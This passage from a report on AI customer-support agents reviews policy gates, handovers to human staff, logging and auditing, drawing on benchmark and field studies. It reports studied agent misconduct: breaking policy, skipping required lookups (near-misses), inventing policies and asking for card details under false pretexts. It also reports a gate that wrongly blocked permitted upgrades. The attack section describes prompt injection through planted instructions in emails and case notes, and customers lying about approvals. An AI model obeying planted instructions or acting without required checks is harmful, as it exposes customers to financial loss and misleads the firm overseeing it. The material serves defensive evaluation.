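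After these checks, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. The researchers tested them with Gemma 4, a small Google model. The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on shop tasks. The starting figures are 36.8% and 13.6% if one reads the policy as letting a single "yes" cover several changes that the agent has announced together.

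The airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. A gate could lower the violation rate just by stopping the agent from acting, so Yu, Kim and Choi measured the share of conversations that succeeded without any violation. That share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline. For the shop it rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but almost all of that gain disappears if one "yes" can cover several changes.

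The gate refused some actions that the policy allows. Passengers with the cheapest tickets may not change flights but may pay for a better cabin. The agent uses the same tool for both, and the compiled rule blocked both. At least four of the 43 refusals the gate would have made in successful airline conversations were wrong for this reason. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules did not reveal it.

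NOMOS also missed parts of the policies, drawing its rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. About half of the remaining shop violations fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule, one of which governs where refunds may go. A bank that compiles its policy this way needs a list of the clauses without rules, because the gate's log will show no refusals under them, which may look reassuring.

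### Dishonest customers and planted instructions

Ordinary tests assume that everyone is honest, but a customer may try to talk the agent into doing something forbidden, or someone may plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a case note. Researchers measure how often such attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

| Test | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the gate |
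|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD, direct attacks | 57.9%, 5.9% | 53.1%, 12.5% |
| LEANGUARD, planted instructions | 22.3%, 3.8% | 53.1%, 12.5% |
| FORGE with strict rules, planted instructions | 14.1%, 0.6% | 83.7%, 33.2% |
| FORGE with selective rules, planted instructions | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% |
| NOMOS in banking, planted instructions | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |

For their attack tests, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's records but not to change anything. In finance, this cut the success rate of direct attacks from 35.6% to zero, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate tasks from 86.7% to zero. About half of all the lost tasks were medical ones in which the gate had refused to register the patient. Excluding medical tasks, the success rate of legitimate tasks still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

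The phone-company tasks were the exception because legitimate work there rarely required a change. Success stayed at about 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Read-only access therefore suits an agent that explains bills. The researchers didn't test a gate that allowed legitimate changes, so these results provide little evidence of how well a gate would separate honest requests from dishonest ones for an agent that has to issue refunds.

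Palumbo and colleagues found that selective rules preserved nearly twice as much legitimate work as strict ones and stopped almost as many attacks. The strict rules refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted material. The selective rules checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its details, such as a payee's account number, had come from. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so a newer one might have different baseline rates.

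In the NOMOS banking test, the rules allowed payments only to people the customer had named or paid before. None of the 288 attacks got money to the attacker. But in eight, the planted instruction led the agent to pay someone the customer had paid before, which the benchmark does not count as a successful attack. With a second model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Of that, $40,000 left the account in a task where the customer had only asked a question. A cap on the total amount would have limited the loss.

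The loss of legitimate work in the banking test was small enough to be due to chance, since the test included only 16 different tasks. In other areas, the same approach reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by up to 76 percentage points, because honest users also wanted the agent to act on details it had found in a document. The same problem arises when a customer asks her bank's agent to pay an attached bill, because the account number appears only in the bill and the gate can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one.

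Kang and colleagues tested lies more directly, using 24 airline requests that the agent should refuse. When no lies were involved, GPT-5.4 refused 75% of the requests in all four tries without PolicyGuard and 100% with it. The figures were 75% and 88% when customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, 71% and 96% when they falsely claimed that the airline had already verified their identity, and 67% and 92% when a note of prior approval was planted. PolicyGuard helped in every case, but the refusal rate stayed below 100% under every kind of lie. A fixed rule that checks the firm's records for a supervisor's approval would not depend on what the customer says, provided that customers and agents can't write to those records.

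### Harm outside the tool call

Sankar and colleagues examined all 289 attacks that succeeded despite their gate and found that the gate had not allowed a change to any record. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the customer, such as a wrong bill amount, an invented policy, or a request for card details on a false pretext. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it.

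The same failure can occur in an honest conversation, because PolicyGuard checks the agent when it tries to issue compensation but not when it only promises it.

Yu and colleagues compared CXBENCH's default set-up, in which software does the filing, with one in which GPT-5.4 had the filing tool. Of the 120 tasks, 20.8% had both the right outcome and the full process when the software filed, compared with 0.8% when the agent did. This seems to be strong evidence for taking the tool away from the agent.

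However, the scoring included checks specific to the way the agent filed. When the researchers removed those checks and rescored the same recorded conversations, the agent with the filing tool reached 18.3%. The remaining difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance. They also ran no new conversations, so the comparison is weak evidence about how agents behave when they have the tool.

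Control over filing still prevents unconfirmed filings, but not missing notices. If a supplier reports a large gain from a gate, the firm should ask whether the scoring gives credit just for having one.

If software rather than the agent delivers the notice, a gate can block any dispute from being filed without a record that the notice was delivered. This doesn't work for advice that the agent has to tailor to the customer's situation.

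Steps that come long before any change need a different kind of control. In τ²-bench's phone repairs, for example, the agent might never change a record, so a gate that acts only on changes has nothing to check. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second model that, after each customer message, worked out the next step in the procedure and told the agent. On its own, GPT-5.4 completed 19% of phone-company tasks in all four tries, compared with 20% with PolicyGuard and 61% with this guidance. The gains were smaller for airline tasks (46% to 62%) and shop tasks (60% to 61%).

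PolicyGuide's guidance resembles the step-by-step method that Balaji and colleagues tested, but the agent keeps all its tools and can ignore the advice. PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so the change goes through if the agent immediately tries again. On airline requests that the agent should refuse, it refused 92% in all four tries with PolicyGuide, compared with 100% with PolicyGuard. A firm that used PolicyGuide would still need a gate to block unauthorised changes.

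## Field experiments on handing over to a human

When a gate blocks a legitimate request, or the agent's tools can't solve a problem, the customer needs a human worker. Escalation helps only if it comes in time and the worker can fix the problem.

### How a handover works

A handover can start when the customer asks for one or when a fixed rule requires it for certain topics, such as a death in the family. It can also start when software detects that the AI agent can't handle a request or that the customer is getting frustrated, or when a human worker watching the conversation steps in.

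*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the UK bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A second model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat. If it finds any, it directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the model's signals can only propose a handover. Fixed rules determine whether it happens, based on a running record of clarifying questions and handover requests, so a single stray word doesn't trigger one. But the record resets when the subject changes, so a customer who asks for a person about a lost card and then about a fee may have to start again.

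The human worker then needs the facts: the conversation so far, which identity checks the customer passed, what the agent changed in the records, what it promised, and any deadline. In the disputed-payment example, the worker also needs to know whether the agent told the customer about the letter. If the handover note says only "disputed card payment", the worker may assume the agent did, and then nobody tells the customer.

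The record should also say why the agent stopped. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format that records an agent's decision that it should not handle a case differently from a timeout or a crash. Without that distinction, a working guardrail could be mistaken for a fault, because the customer gets no answer from the agent either way. CHAP is a draft, and there is no evidence yet that it improves handovers.

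The worker also needs the power to put things right, not just access to the record the agent has already checked. In a sample chat from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, a customer had paid 653 yuan and got only 598 back. The agent checked the refund and told the customer there was nothing wrong with it. A human worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest.

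### Missed and needless escalations

An agent makes a missed escalation when it keeps a case that it then gets wrong. It makes a needless escalation when it hands over a case that it would have got right. (By this definition, handing over a customer who asked for a person can count as needless, so a firm should count those requests separately.)

Many agents could hand over to a human whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces missed escalations but adds needless ones. Suppose a bank's agent takes 1,000 calls and would get 100 wrong if it handed none over, and each handover costs $6 in staff time.

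| Agent hands over below this confidence | Calls handed over | Needless | Missed | Total cost if a miss costs $24 | Total cost if a miss costs $240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 35 | 55 | $1,800 | $13,680 |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 20 | $1,680 | $6,000 |
| 95% | 450 | 354 | 4 | $2,796 | $3,660 |

If a missed escalation costs $24, the 80% threshold is the cheapest of the three. If it costs $240, the bank should choose 95% and accept that most of its handovers will be unnecessary.

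DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold in general. If the agent is right with probability p and a wrong action costs w, then acting costs (1 − p) × w on average. If escalating costs e, the agent should escalate when

(1 − p) × w > e, which means p < 1 − e/w

If handing over to a human costs $6, the best confidence threshold is 75% when a mistake costs $24 and 97.5% when it costs $240. Using one threshold for all topics is therefore wasteful, because a request to cancel an insurance policy needs much higher confidence than a question about branch opening hours.

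The formula assumes that human workers are always right. If they get a share h of these cases wrong, at the same cost per mistake, the threshold falls to 1 − h − e/w. With h at 5%, it falls from 97.5% to 92.5%. The formula also ignores waiting time. At the 95% threshold, a frightened caller may have to wait behind some of the 354 people whom the agent could have helped, so needless escalations can harm other customers as well as cost money.

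### Whether models can tell when to escalate

A threshold works only if the agent's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

The researchers measured how cautious the models were by telling them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each situation. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once that accuracy passed about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was about 91%. A bank that swapped one for the other could greatly change how many calls reached its staff without changing its policy.

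Without the accuracy figure, models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan applications but overestimated it by up to 27 points when predicting whether people would find a comment toxic. Adjusting its confidence by the same amount on every task would have made one of these errors worse.

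Telling the model how bad a wrong answer was compared with escalating helped if it also had time to reason. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, the share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model that they trained to work through this comparison chose correctly almost every time when it was given the accuracy of its predictions, but only about 84% of the time when it had to estimate that accuracy, as a support agent usually must. These were small models making one-off predictions, so the results do not show how often a current support agent escalates wrongly.

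A fixed trigger avoids the need for confidence, but software still has to recognise when the trigger applies. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a support agent had followed a rule to escalate when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was right 56% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% for GPT-5.5.

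Recognising a repeated request in new words is the hard part, because a message that adds new information doesn't count as a repeat. Mazza and Levi got GPT-5.4-nano to 82% by having it answer narrower questions and using ordinary code to combine the answers. A firm could use the same approach for its own triggers.

Frustration is harder still to detect. At NatWest, yes-or-no ratings by an LLM judge and the bank's experts agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether a conversation was likely to frustrate the customer. In a separate test of the bank's handover model, more than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one. But that test used set phrases designed to trigger a handover, and a customer whose former partner is listening may not say anything like them. Atreya and colleagues report no results from live customers.

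### The supervised agent at Alibaba

The most detailed field evidence on handovers comes from an experiment on Taobao, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026). Alibaba ran the experiment in August 2024, so the agent is more than two years old.

Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. For the first two weeks of August, both groups handled every chat themselves. For the next 17 days, the 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the AI agent on chats that Alibaba's software classified as suitable for it, and handled the rest themselves. The 345 workers in the control group continued as before. The researchers compared how the two groups' results changed.

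The whole experiment covered 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were suitable for the agent. These involved standard problems, often about payments. Each had a human worker assigned to it who could watch and take over at any time, though workers typically had about three chats open at once. Two programs also checked the chat, one for requests beyond the agent's abilities and one for signs of frustration or doubt. Either program could pass the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it.

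In the suitable chats, the agent reduced average duration by 16.8%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not significant, but that is weak reassurance because the data are consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 5 points. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points.

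The agent also affected the unsuitable chats, which the treatment group handled without it. In these chats, duration fell by 1.8% and ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from them less often, apparently because the agent had reduced their workload. Ratings across all chats did not change significantly, so a firm that tracked only its overall average would have missed the large fall in ratings among customers who dealt with the agent.

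### Results by type of handover

About 65% of the agent's chats ended up with a human worker, even though Alibaba had chosen them as suitable for the agent. To compare the types of handover, Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one handled entirely by a control worker. They matched on features such as the topic, the worker's record, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded.

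| How the handover began | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| The supervising worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues read changes in the logarithm of duration directly as percentages, which overstates large falls and understates large rises. The table converts them. The only significant change in repeat contacts is the 6-point rise, and every change in ratings is significant except the first.)

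Handovers for technical reasons took longer, but quality was about the same as in chats handled by people throughout. Handovers prompted by customer frustration went badly on every measure. They tended to come late in the chat, after the customer had become much more negative. Handovers that the worker started came earlier and had better results than those prompted by frustration, although ratings still fell.

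Workers also put less effort into chats with frustrated customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover. An LLM judge rated them as proactive in 44% of these chats and 58% of those handed over for technical reasons. They showed about as much empathy but asked fewer useful questions and offered worse solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back.

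Pay may also have affected how hard workers tried. Alibaba paid a quality bonus on chats that were unsuitable for the agent, but according to the study, pay for suitable chats depended only on their number. If so, a worker earned nothing extra for handling an angry customer well. That could explain low effort in general, but not why workers tried harder after technical handovers.

The comparisons between types rest on matching, not random assignment, and the frustration result is the most open to doubt. Chats that begin alike can go differently. The alarm picked out the agent's chats in which customers had become angry, while the matched control chats included many that stayed friendly. Some of those angry customers would have become angry with a human worker too, so the 0.93-point fall mixes the effects of the agent, the late handover and the kind of conversation that sets off the alarm.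 Similarly, workers may have stepped in where they saw a good chance of success.

This kind of selection can't easily explain why ratings fell by 0.86 points in chats with no handover, where neither the software nor the worker detected a problem. Weighting each type of chat by its number suggests that these chats account for more than half of the total fall in ratings. Customers in this group did not come back more often, so the agent probably solved their problems about as often as a person would have. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, which better handovers alone would not have fixed.

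A better agent would need fewer technical handovers, but the remaining cases might be harder. Alibaba's experiment can't show how today's models would perform, but its results on timing and effort concern people as much as software. Whichever model a customer spoke to first, the case is still difficult if she is angry and the worker who takes over is tired and handling three other chats.

Wang and colleagues also consider giving supervision to specialists, which the experiment did not test. People who did nothing else might notice frustration sooner, but they would deal with upset customers all day and could lose touch with ordinary support work. The firm would also lose the benefit that the treatment group's other customers received.

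### When AI only advises the worker

Handover problems don't arise if a human worker runs the conversation from the start and the AI only makes suggestions. Alibaba tested this arrangement too, in January and February 2024, with 5,940 workers who had less than a year in the job. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2.56 million chats from the four-week trial and the four weeks before it.

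Alibaba gave a random half of the workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about a fifth of chats. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points. If a worker used it in every chat, the estimated effects would be 4.1% and 0.18 points. Repeat contacts within three days did not change.

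The supervised agent saved much more time per chat, but it lowered ratings, whereas the assistant raised them slightly. The two trials covered different problems and different workers, so the difference in their results does not isolate the effect of having a human in charge.

With the assistant's advice, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose among the fifth of workers who had the best ratings before the trial. Ni and colleagues found that these workers spent longer in other chats when they used the assistant, which may have interrupted a routine that already worked. In an earlier study of technical support for businesses, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that less skilled workers gained most. The assistant they studied raised the number of problems solved per hour, with little average change in customer satisfaction.

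A firm might combine the two arrangements by giving an AI assistant to the worker who takes over from the agent, but evidence from another trial suggests caution. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI suggestions did poorly when the worker had to recover from an earlier service failure, as anyone who takes over a frustrated customer must.

### The evidence from regulated services

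No published randomised trial appears to have tested handovers from an AI customer support agent to a human in banking, insurance, telecom or energy. The nearest experiments come from a hospital, a phone company and a consumer lender.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised trial at a hospital's outpatient reception. The researchers analysed results from 2,164 patients. Half dealt with nurses alone. The rest spoke mainly to a voice chatbot, and a nurse immediately reviewed or changed the answer when software detected uncertainty. Average satisfaction was 3.91 with the chatbot and nurse, and 3.39 with nurses alone. Signs of negative emotion appeared in 2.4% of cases with the chatbot and nurse, and in 7.8% with nurses alone.

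This is the opposite of the result at Alibaba, where ratings fell. One reason may be that nurses helped immediately, so they could correct a doubtful answer before the patient got frustrated. But 20 nurses rotated between the two arrangements in four-hour shifts, and the analysis apparently did not account for differences between nurses or shifts, so the gap is less certain than it would seem from the number of patients.

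Patients also couldn't judge the most important failure, which was the software missing an uncertain or potentially harmful answer. The researchers later identified 40 such answers, and the software had missed six. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. The trial did not measure what happened to patients afterwards or how much work the software saved the nurses.

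Another hospital system avoided missed escalations by having a registered nurse check and sign off each of the 1,606 calls it made to prepare patients for procedures. The researchers estimated that this took about 9 minutes of nursing time per patient, compared with 20 minutes for the usual calls. However, the 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate, and the study had no control group.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a large telecom company that replaced its phone menus with an older kind of voice AI. At first, customers spent longer with the machine and asked for a human more often, but both effects were temporary. A firm that measures demand for human workers only in the first weeks after launch may overestimate how many it will need. Alibaba's 17-day experiment may have the same problem.

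The lending experiment followed people for much longer. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that phoned borrowers who were late with a payment. The company randomly assigned some borrowers to human callers throughout, and others to an AI caller through the fifth day after the due date and human callers from the sixth.

By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, in present value, than human callers had. After humans took over the AI's calls, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each later payment.

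Choi and colleagues studied scripted AI callers from 2021 and 2022 that pressed people to pay. A customer who calls about a disputed payment wants the conversation to succeed, so the lasting effect might be smaller or absent in customer support. The finding that a better AI leaves harder cases for humans seems more likely to carry over. When the company improved its AI, the AI collected about 3 points more by day 5, and the human callers collected about 3 points less on day 6 because their remaining cases were harder. A bank that upgrades its agent should likewise expect each remaining handover to take more skill, and should not judge its staff by their old success rates.

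Alibaba's results may not carry over to regulated services. Taobao's agent had a human worker assigned from the start, while a bank may send the customer to a queue, ask her to prove her identity again, and transfer her to the fraud team. Alibaba measured ratings and repeat contacts within seven days, neither of which would reveal a missing legal notice whose effect appears weeks later. An alarm for frustration is also a poor way to find customers who need protection, because someone who is afraid, confused or ashamed of a debt may stay polite and give up.

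A bank could fill much of this gap with its own trial. For routine requests, it could randomly vary how readily the software hands over, instead of comparing customers the alarm flagged with those it didn't. It would follow each case to resolution, checking the records and required notices as well as the ratings. It should also measure how long customers wait and whether workers can fix the problem without another transfer. Customers who ask for a person or mention a threat should reach a human in every arm of the trial.

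## Logs and figures from deployed systems

A deployed support agent produces new evidence with every customer contact. The firm keeps most of it in its logs and publishes a few summary figures.

### What a useful log holds

To explain one contact months later, a bank needs more than the transcript.

| Entry | In the disputed payment |
|---|---|
| Messages with times, and the recording of a phone call | What the agent and the customer said about the letter |
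| Records consulted | The transaction and the statement date as they stood during the call |
| Tool calls and their results | The identity check, the search for the payment, the draft dispute |
| Versions of the model, prompt and policy | The wording on written confirmation that the agent was working from |
| Gate decisions | Each refused call and the rule behind the refusal |
| Confirmations | The exact details the customer approved |
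| Handovers | Why the agent stopped, what it passed on, and who took over when |

The bank should copy the records the agent consulted, or note their version, because the account will have changed by the time anyone investigates. The log entries must also stay in order, since only their order shows whether the customer heard a notice before or after she confirmed.

A log should be hard to alter because it may contain evidence against the firm that keeps it. CXBENCH's software writes what Yu and colleagues call an append-only trace, in which new entries go at the end and never overwrite earlier ones. A bank can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing one entry then changes every later fingerprint. If an outside party regularly receives the latest fingerprint, the bank can't alter earlier entries without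 risking detection. Fingerprints don't show whether an entry was accurate or complete when it was written.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) sets five conditions for auditing an agent's actions after the fact. An auditor must be able to recover the actions, check them against policy and determine who is responsible for them. The records must also be intact and cover the system's whole life cycle. The paper argues that most deployed systems fall short because their records can rarely be checked against policy automatically and are seldom protected against undetected changes.

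According to *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), faults in how the parts of a newly deployed agent system fit together cause more failures than mistakes on individual tasks do, and can hide those mistakes from monitoring. A bank should therefore check the log itself first, for example by comparing the number of disputes in its dispute system with the number of filings in the log.

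The log also has to link contacts from the same customer. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but still break the policy as a whole. Suppose a phone company limits goodwill credits to $50 each and $100 per customer per month. Five $45 credits in one month would each pass the $50 limit but total $225, and a reviewer who read the five conversations separately would find nothing wrong.

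### Reconstructing one disputed contact

Suppose the customer with the $240 payment complains a month after her call. The bank hasn't credited the money because it never received her letter, and she says nobody told her to send one.

The investigator finds the contact's number in the dispute record and opens the log for that contact. The log shows a successful identity check, a search that found the right payment, a draft, the customer's confirmation and the filing. None of the agent's messages mentions a letter. The investigator also listens to the recording, because the transcript may be missing a sentence or include one that the customer never heard when the line cut out.

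The customer was right, and the investigator has to find the cause. The log shows which policy text the agent had. If that text included the notice, the model failed to follow an instruction, and the bank should use software to deliver the notice instead. If an update that morning had removed the notice, the bank needs to correct the text. If the notice was in a separate document that the agent never opened, the fault is in how the agent searches.

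Once the cause is known, the investigator can search the logs for every dispute call without a notice since the fault began. The bank can then contact the customers who made those calls, who may also be waiting for money even if they haven't complained.

### The agent's explanation of itself

The agent's own explanation to the investigator of why it left out the notice would be weak evidence, though it would probably be fluent. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other reply, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It has no dependable access to the computation behind its earlier message. If the bank has changed models since the call, the explanation would come from a different model.

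Notes that a model writes before it acts are somewhat better than explanations it gives afterwards, because they existed when it acted, but they can leave out what influenced the action. The log can show that a factual claim in an explanation is wrong. For example, an agent may report that it checked the statement date when the log contains no such lookup.

The agent's explanation can still suggest a test. If the agent replies that it thought the customer already knew about the letter, the investigator can restore the earlier records and rerun the call many times, with and without the remark that might have given that impression. A clear difference in how often the agent omits the notice is much better evidence than its explanation.

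### Logging and privacy

A complete log also puts customers at risk, because it may hold card numbers, medical details, voice recordings, or a customer's remark that she is afraid of a former partner. A leak or a curious employee can do more damage when the bank keeps more data and lets more people read it.

A bank can mask card numbers before storing a conversation, restrict who may read the rest, and record each time someone reads it. But if it also masks names and amounts, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent misheard a surname or disputed the wrong amount.

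Deletion involves a similar trade-off. A bank that deletes conversations after 30 days protects its customers' privacy, but a debit card investigation can take up to 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before a customer learns that something went wrong. The law also requires firms to keep some records for a minimum period. A bank can delete conversations even if nobody can alter its log, by keeping the personal text in a separate store and only its fingerprint in the log. Deleting the text then leaves the chain of fingerprints intact, although an investigator can no longer read what anyone said.

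### Finding 1,000 harmful contacts among a million

Most harmed customers don't complain, so the bank has to look for mistakes. Suppose its agent handles a million contacts in a month and harms the customer in 1,000 of them. Reviewers need five minutes to read a trace.

A random 2% sample contains 20,000 traces and about 20 of the harmful ones. Finding 20 is consistent with roughly 600 to 1,550 harmful contacts in the whole month, which is a fair estimate of the harm rate. But the sample is a very poor way to find the people who need help, because it misses about 980 of them.

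An LLM judge can read every trace. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 contacts are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 harmful contacts and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 50 of its 50,850 flags would be a harmful contact.

A risk-based sample concentrates on contacts where harm is more likely, such as those in which money moved, the gate refused a call, or the policy had just changed. Suppose 50,000 contacts fit this description and include 600 of the harmful ones. Reviewers who read 20,000 of the 50,000 at random would find about 240 harmful contacts.

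| Method | Traces people read | Harmful contacts found | Reading time per harmful contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% sample | 20,000 | 20 | 83 hours |
| Risk-based sample | 20,000 | 240 | 7 hours |
| LLM judge, with people reading every flag | 50,850 | 900 | 5 hours |

The judge flags by far the most harmful contacts, but reading its flags takes more than 4,200 hours a month. Reviewers who see about 55 false alarms for every real error may also start to dismiss flags without reading them properly. The non-profit Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who operate it or miss critical failures. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave the same 900 harmful contacts among 10,890 flags, which would take about 900 hours a month to read.

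The judge also misses 100 harmful contacts, which are hard to find because they are spread among the 949,150 traces it didn't flag. A random sample of 20,000 of those traces would contain about two, and finding two would be consistent with a total of about 10 to 340 missed contacts.

The bank can also check the judge against complaints. Suppose reviewers match the month's complaints with their traces and confirm that 40 involved harm. If the judge flagged only 24 of the 40, it caught 60%, which casts doubt on the supposed 90%. Customers don't complain about mistakes they don't notice, so the bank should also test the judge on traces with known mistakes of that kind.

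Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful an automatic judge will be here. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, compared automatic judgments with 5,000 human labels. They were right 91.7% of the time about serious business risks and 82.6% about false or unsupported statements. But a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the million contacts above. A bank needs separate figures for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and neither can be worked out from the 88% agreement between CXBENCH's judge and a human expert.

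The method of review can also change the result several-fold. In the LEANGUARD experiment, fixed rules found violations in 2% of the conversations without a gate. Sankar and colleagues also asked an LLM judge to look for calls that broke the written policy, and it flagged 9.7% of these conversations. The rules couldn't detect missing confirmations, and some of the judge's flags may be false alarms, so the true rate is probably between the two.

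### Near-misses

A reviewer who looks only for harm misses cases in which the agent was lucky. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a booking she says she made this morning. If the agent cancels without checking the booking time and she is right, the outcome is correct, but the agent would also have cancelled for someone who was lying or mistaken.

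*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find such cases in traces. It defines a near-miss as a run in which the agent reaches the right outcome without ever obtaining the information it needed to know that the action was allowed. In CXBENCH's terms, this is a false-pass in which the missing step is a lookup.

Their method uses ToolGuard, the system that turns a written policy into fixed code. The software goes through a finished conversation and runs the policy code for each tool call that changed a record. When the code needs a fact, such as the booking date, the software searches the earlier part of the conversation for any lookup that returned it. A statement from the customer does not count. If there is no such lookup, the software reports a near-miss.

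The researchers ran six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, four times each. Near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 17.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.1%. Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was available before moving a passenger to it. Some sent refunds or charges to the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

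Models that broke the policy more often did not consistently have more near-misses, so a firm can't infer one rate from the other. These results come from 2025-era models on one set of tasks, and newer agents may check more carefully.

Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write code to find near-misses in the traces, and compared the results with one researcher's labels for about 400 runs. The code from Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. The code from GPT-5.1-Codex also found all the near-misses, but about 60% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score rests on only about 28 near-misses, and the researchers used the same runs to choose the better detector.

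Near-misses could be especially useful in live service because they are much more common than harm. Suppose an agent skips the date check in 10% of cancellations, and 1% of customers give the wrong date. If the two are unrelated, one cancellation in 1,000 goes wrong. A sample of 300 would probably contain no wrong cancellations but about 30 skipped checks, which is enough to reveal the problem.

Firms can sometimes audit agents for skipped steps without policy code. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) introduces AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that uses AI to extract rules from an agent's own instructions and then checks traces against them. On 424 customer-service traces from τ²-bench, it found violations that outcome scoring had missed. A firm that uses such a tool must still check that the instructions are complete, because the audit won't check for a legal notice that they leave out.

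### Resolution, containment and satisfaction

Firms usually describe their agents' performance with three other figures. The containment rate is the share of contacts handled without a human worker. The resolution rate is meant to be the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, but firms measure it in several ways. The satisfaction rate is the share of customers who gave a favourable rating, out of those who gave any rating.

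Suppose 1,000 customers message a bank's AI agent. The agent solves the problem for 600 and hands 150 to a human. The other 250 give up on the chat. Of these, 100 phone the bank, 50 start a new chat within a week, and 100 drop the matter. At the end of the chats, 200 customers rate the agent, and 170 of the ratings are favourable.

| Figure | What the bank counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Chats with no human worker | 85% |
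| Satisfaction | Favourable ratings among the 200 given | 85% |
| Resolution, messaging only | No handover and no new chat within a week | 80% |
| Resolution, all channels | No handover, and no new chat or call within a week | 70% |
| Problems the agent solved | Cases that the bank follows to their end | 60% |

Customers who dropped the matter count as resolved whichever channels the bank checks, and those who phoned also count if it checks only messaging. An agent that makes it harder to reach a person can therefore raise containment and resolution rates without solving more problems.

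ByteDance avoids part of this problem by counting a session as resolved only if the user marked it as resolved, so a customer who leaves without saying so counts as unresolved. In a live randomised comparison, a newly trained model raised the resolution rate by 28.9% in community support and reduced handovers by 6.1%. The starting levels aren't stated, so these changes don't show how many users still left without an answer.

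### Klarna's figures and its change of course

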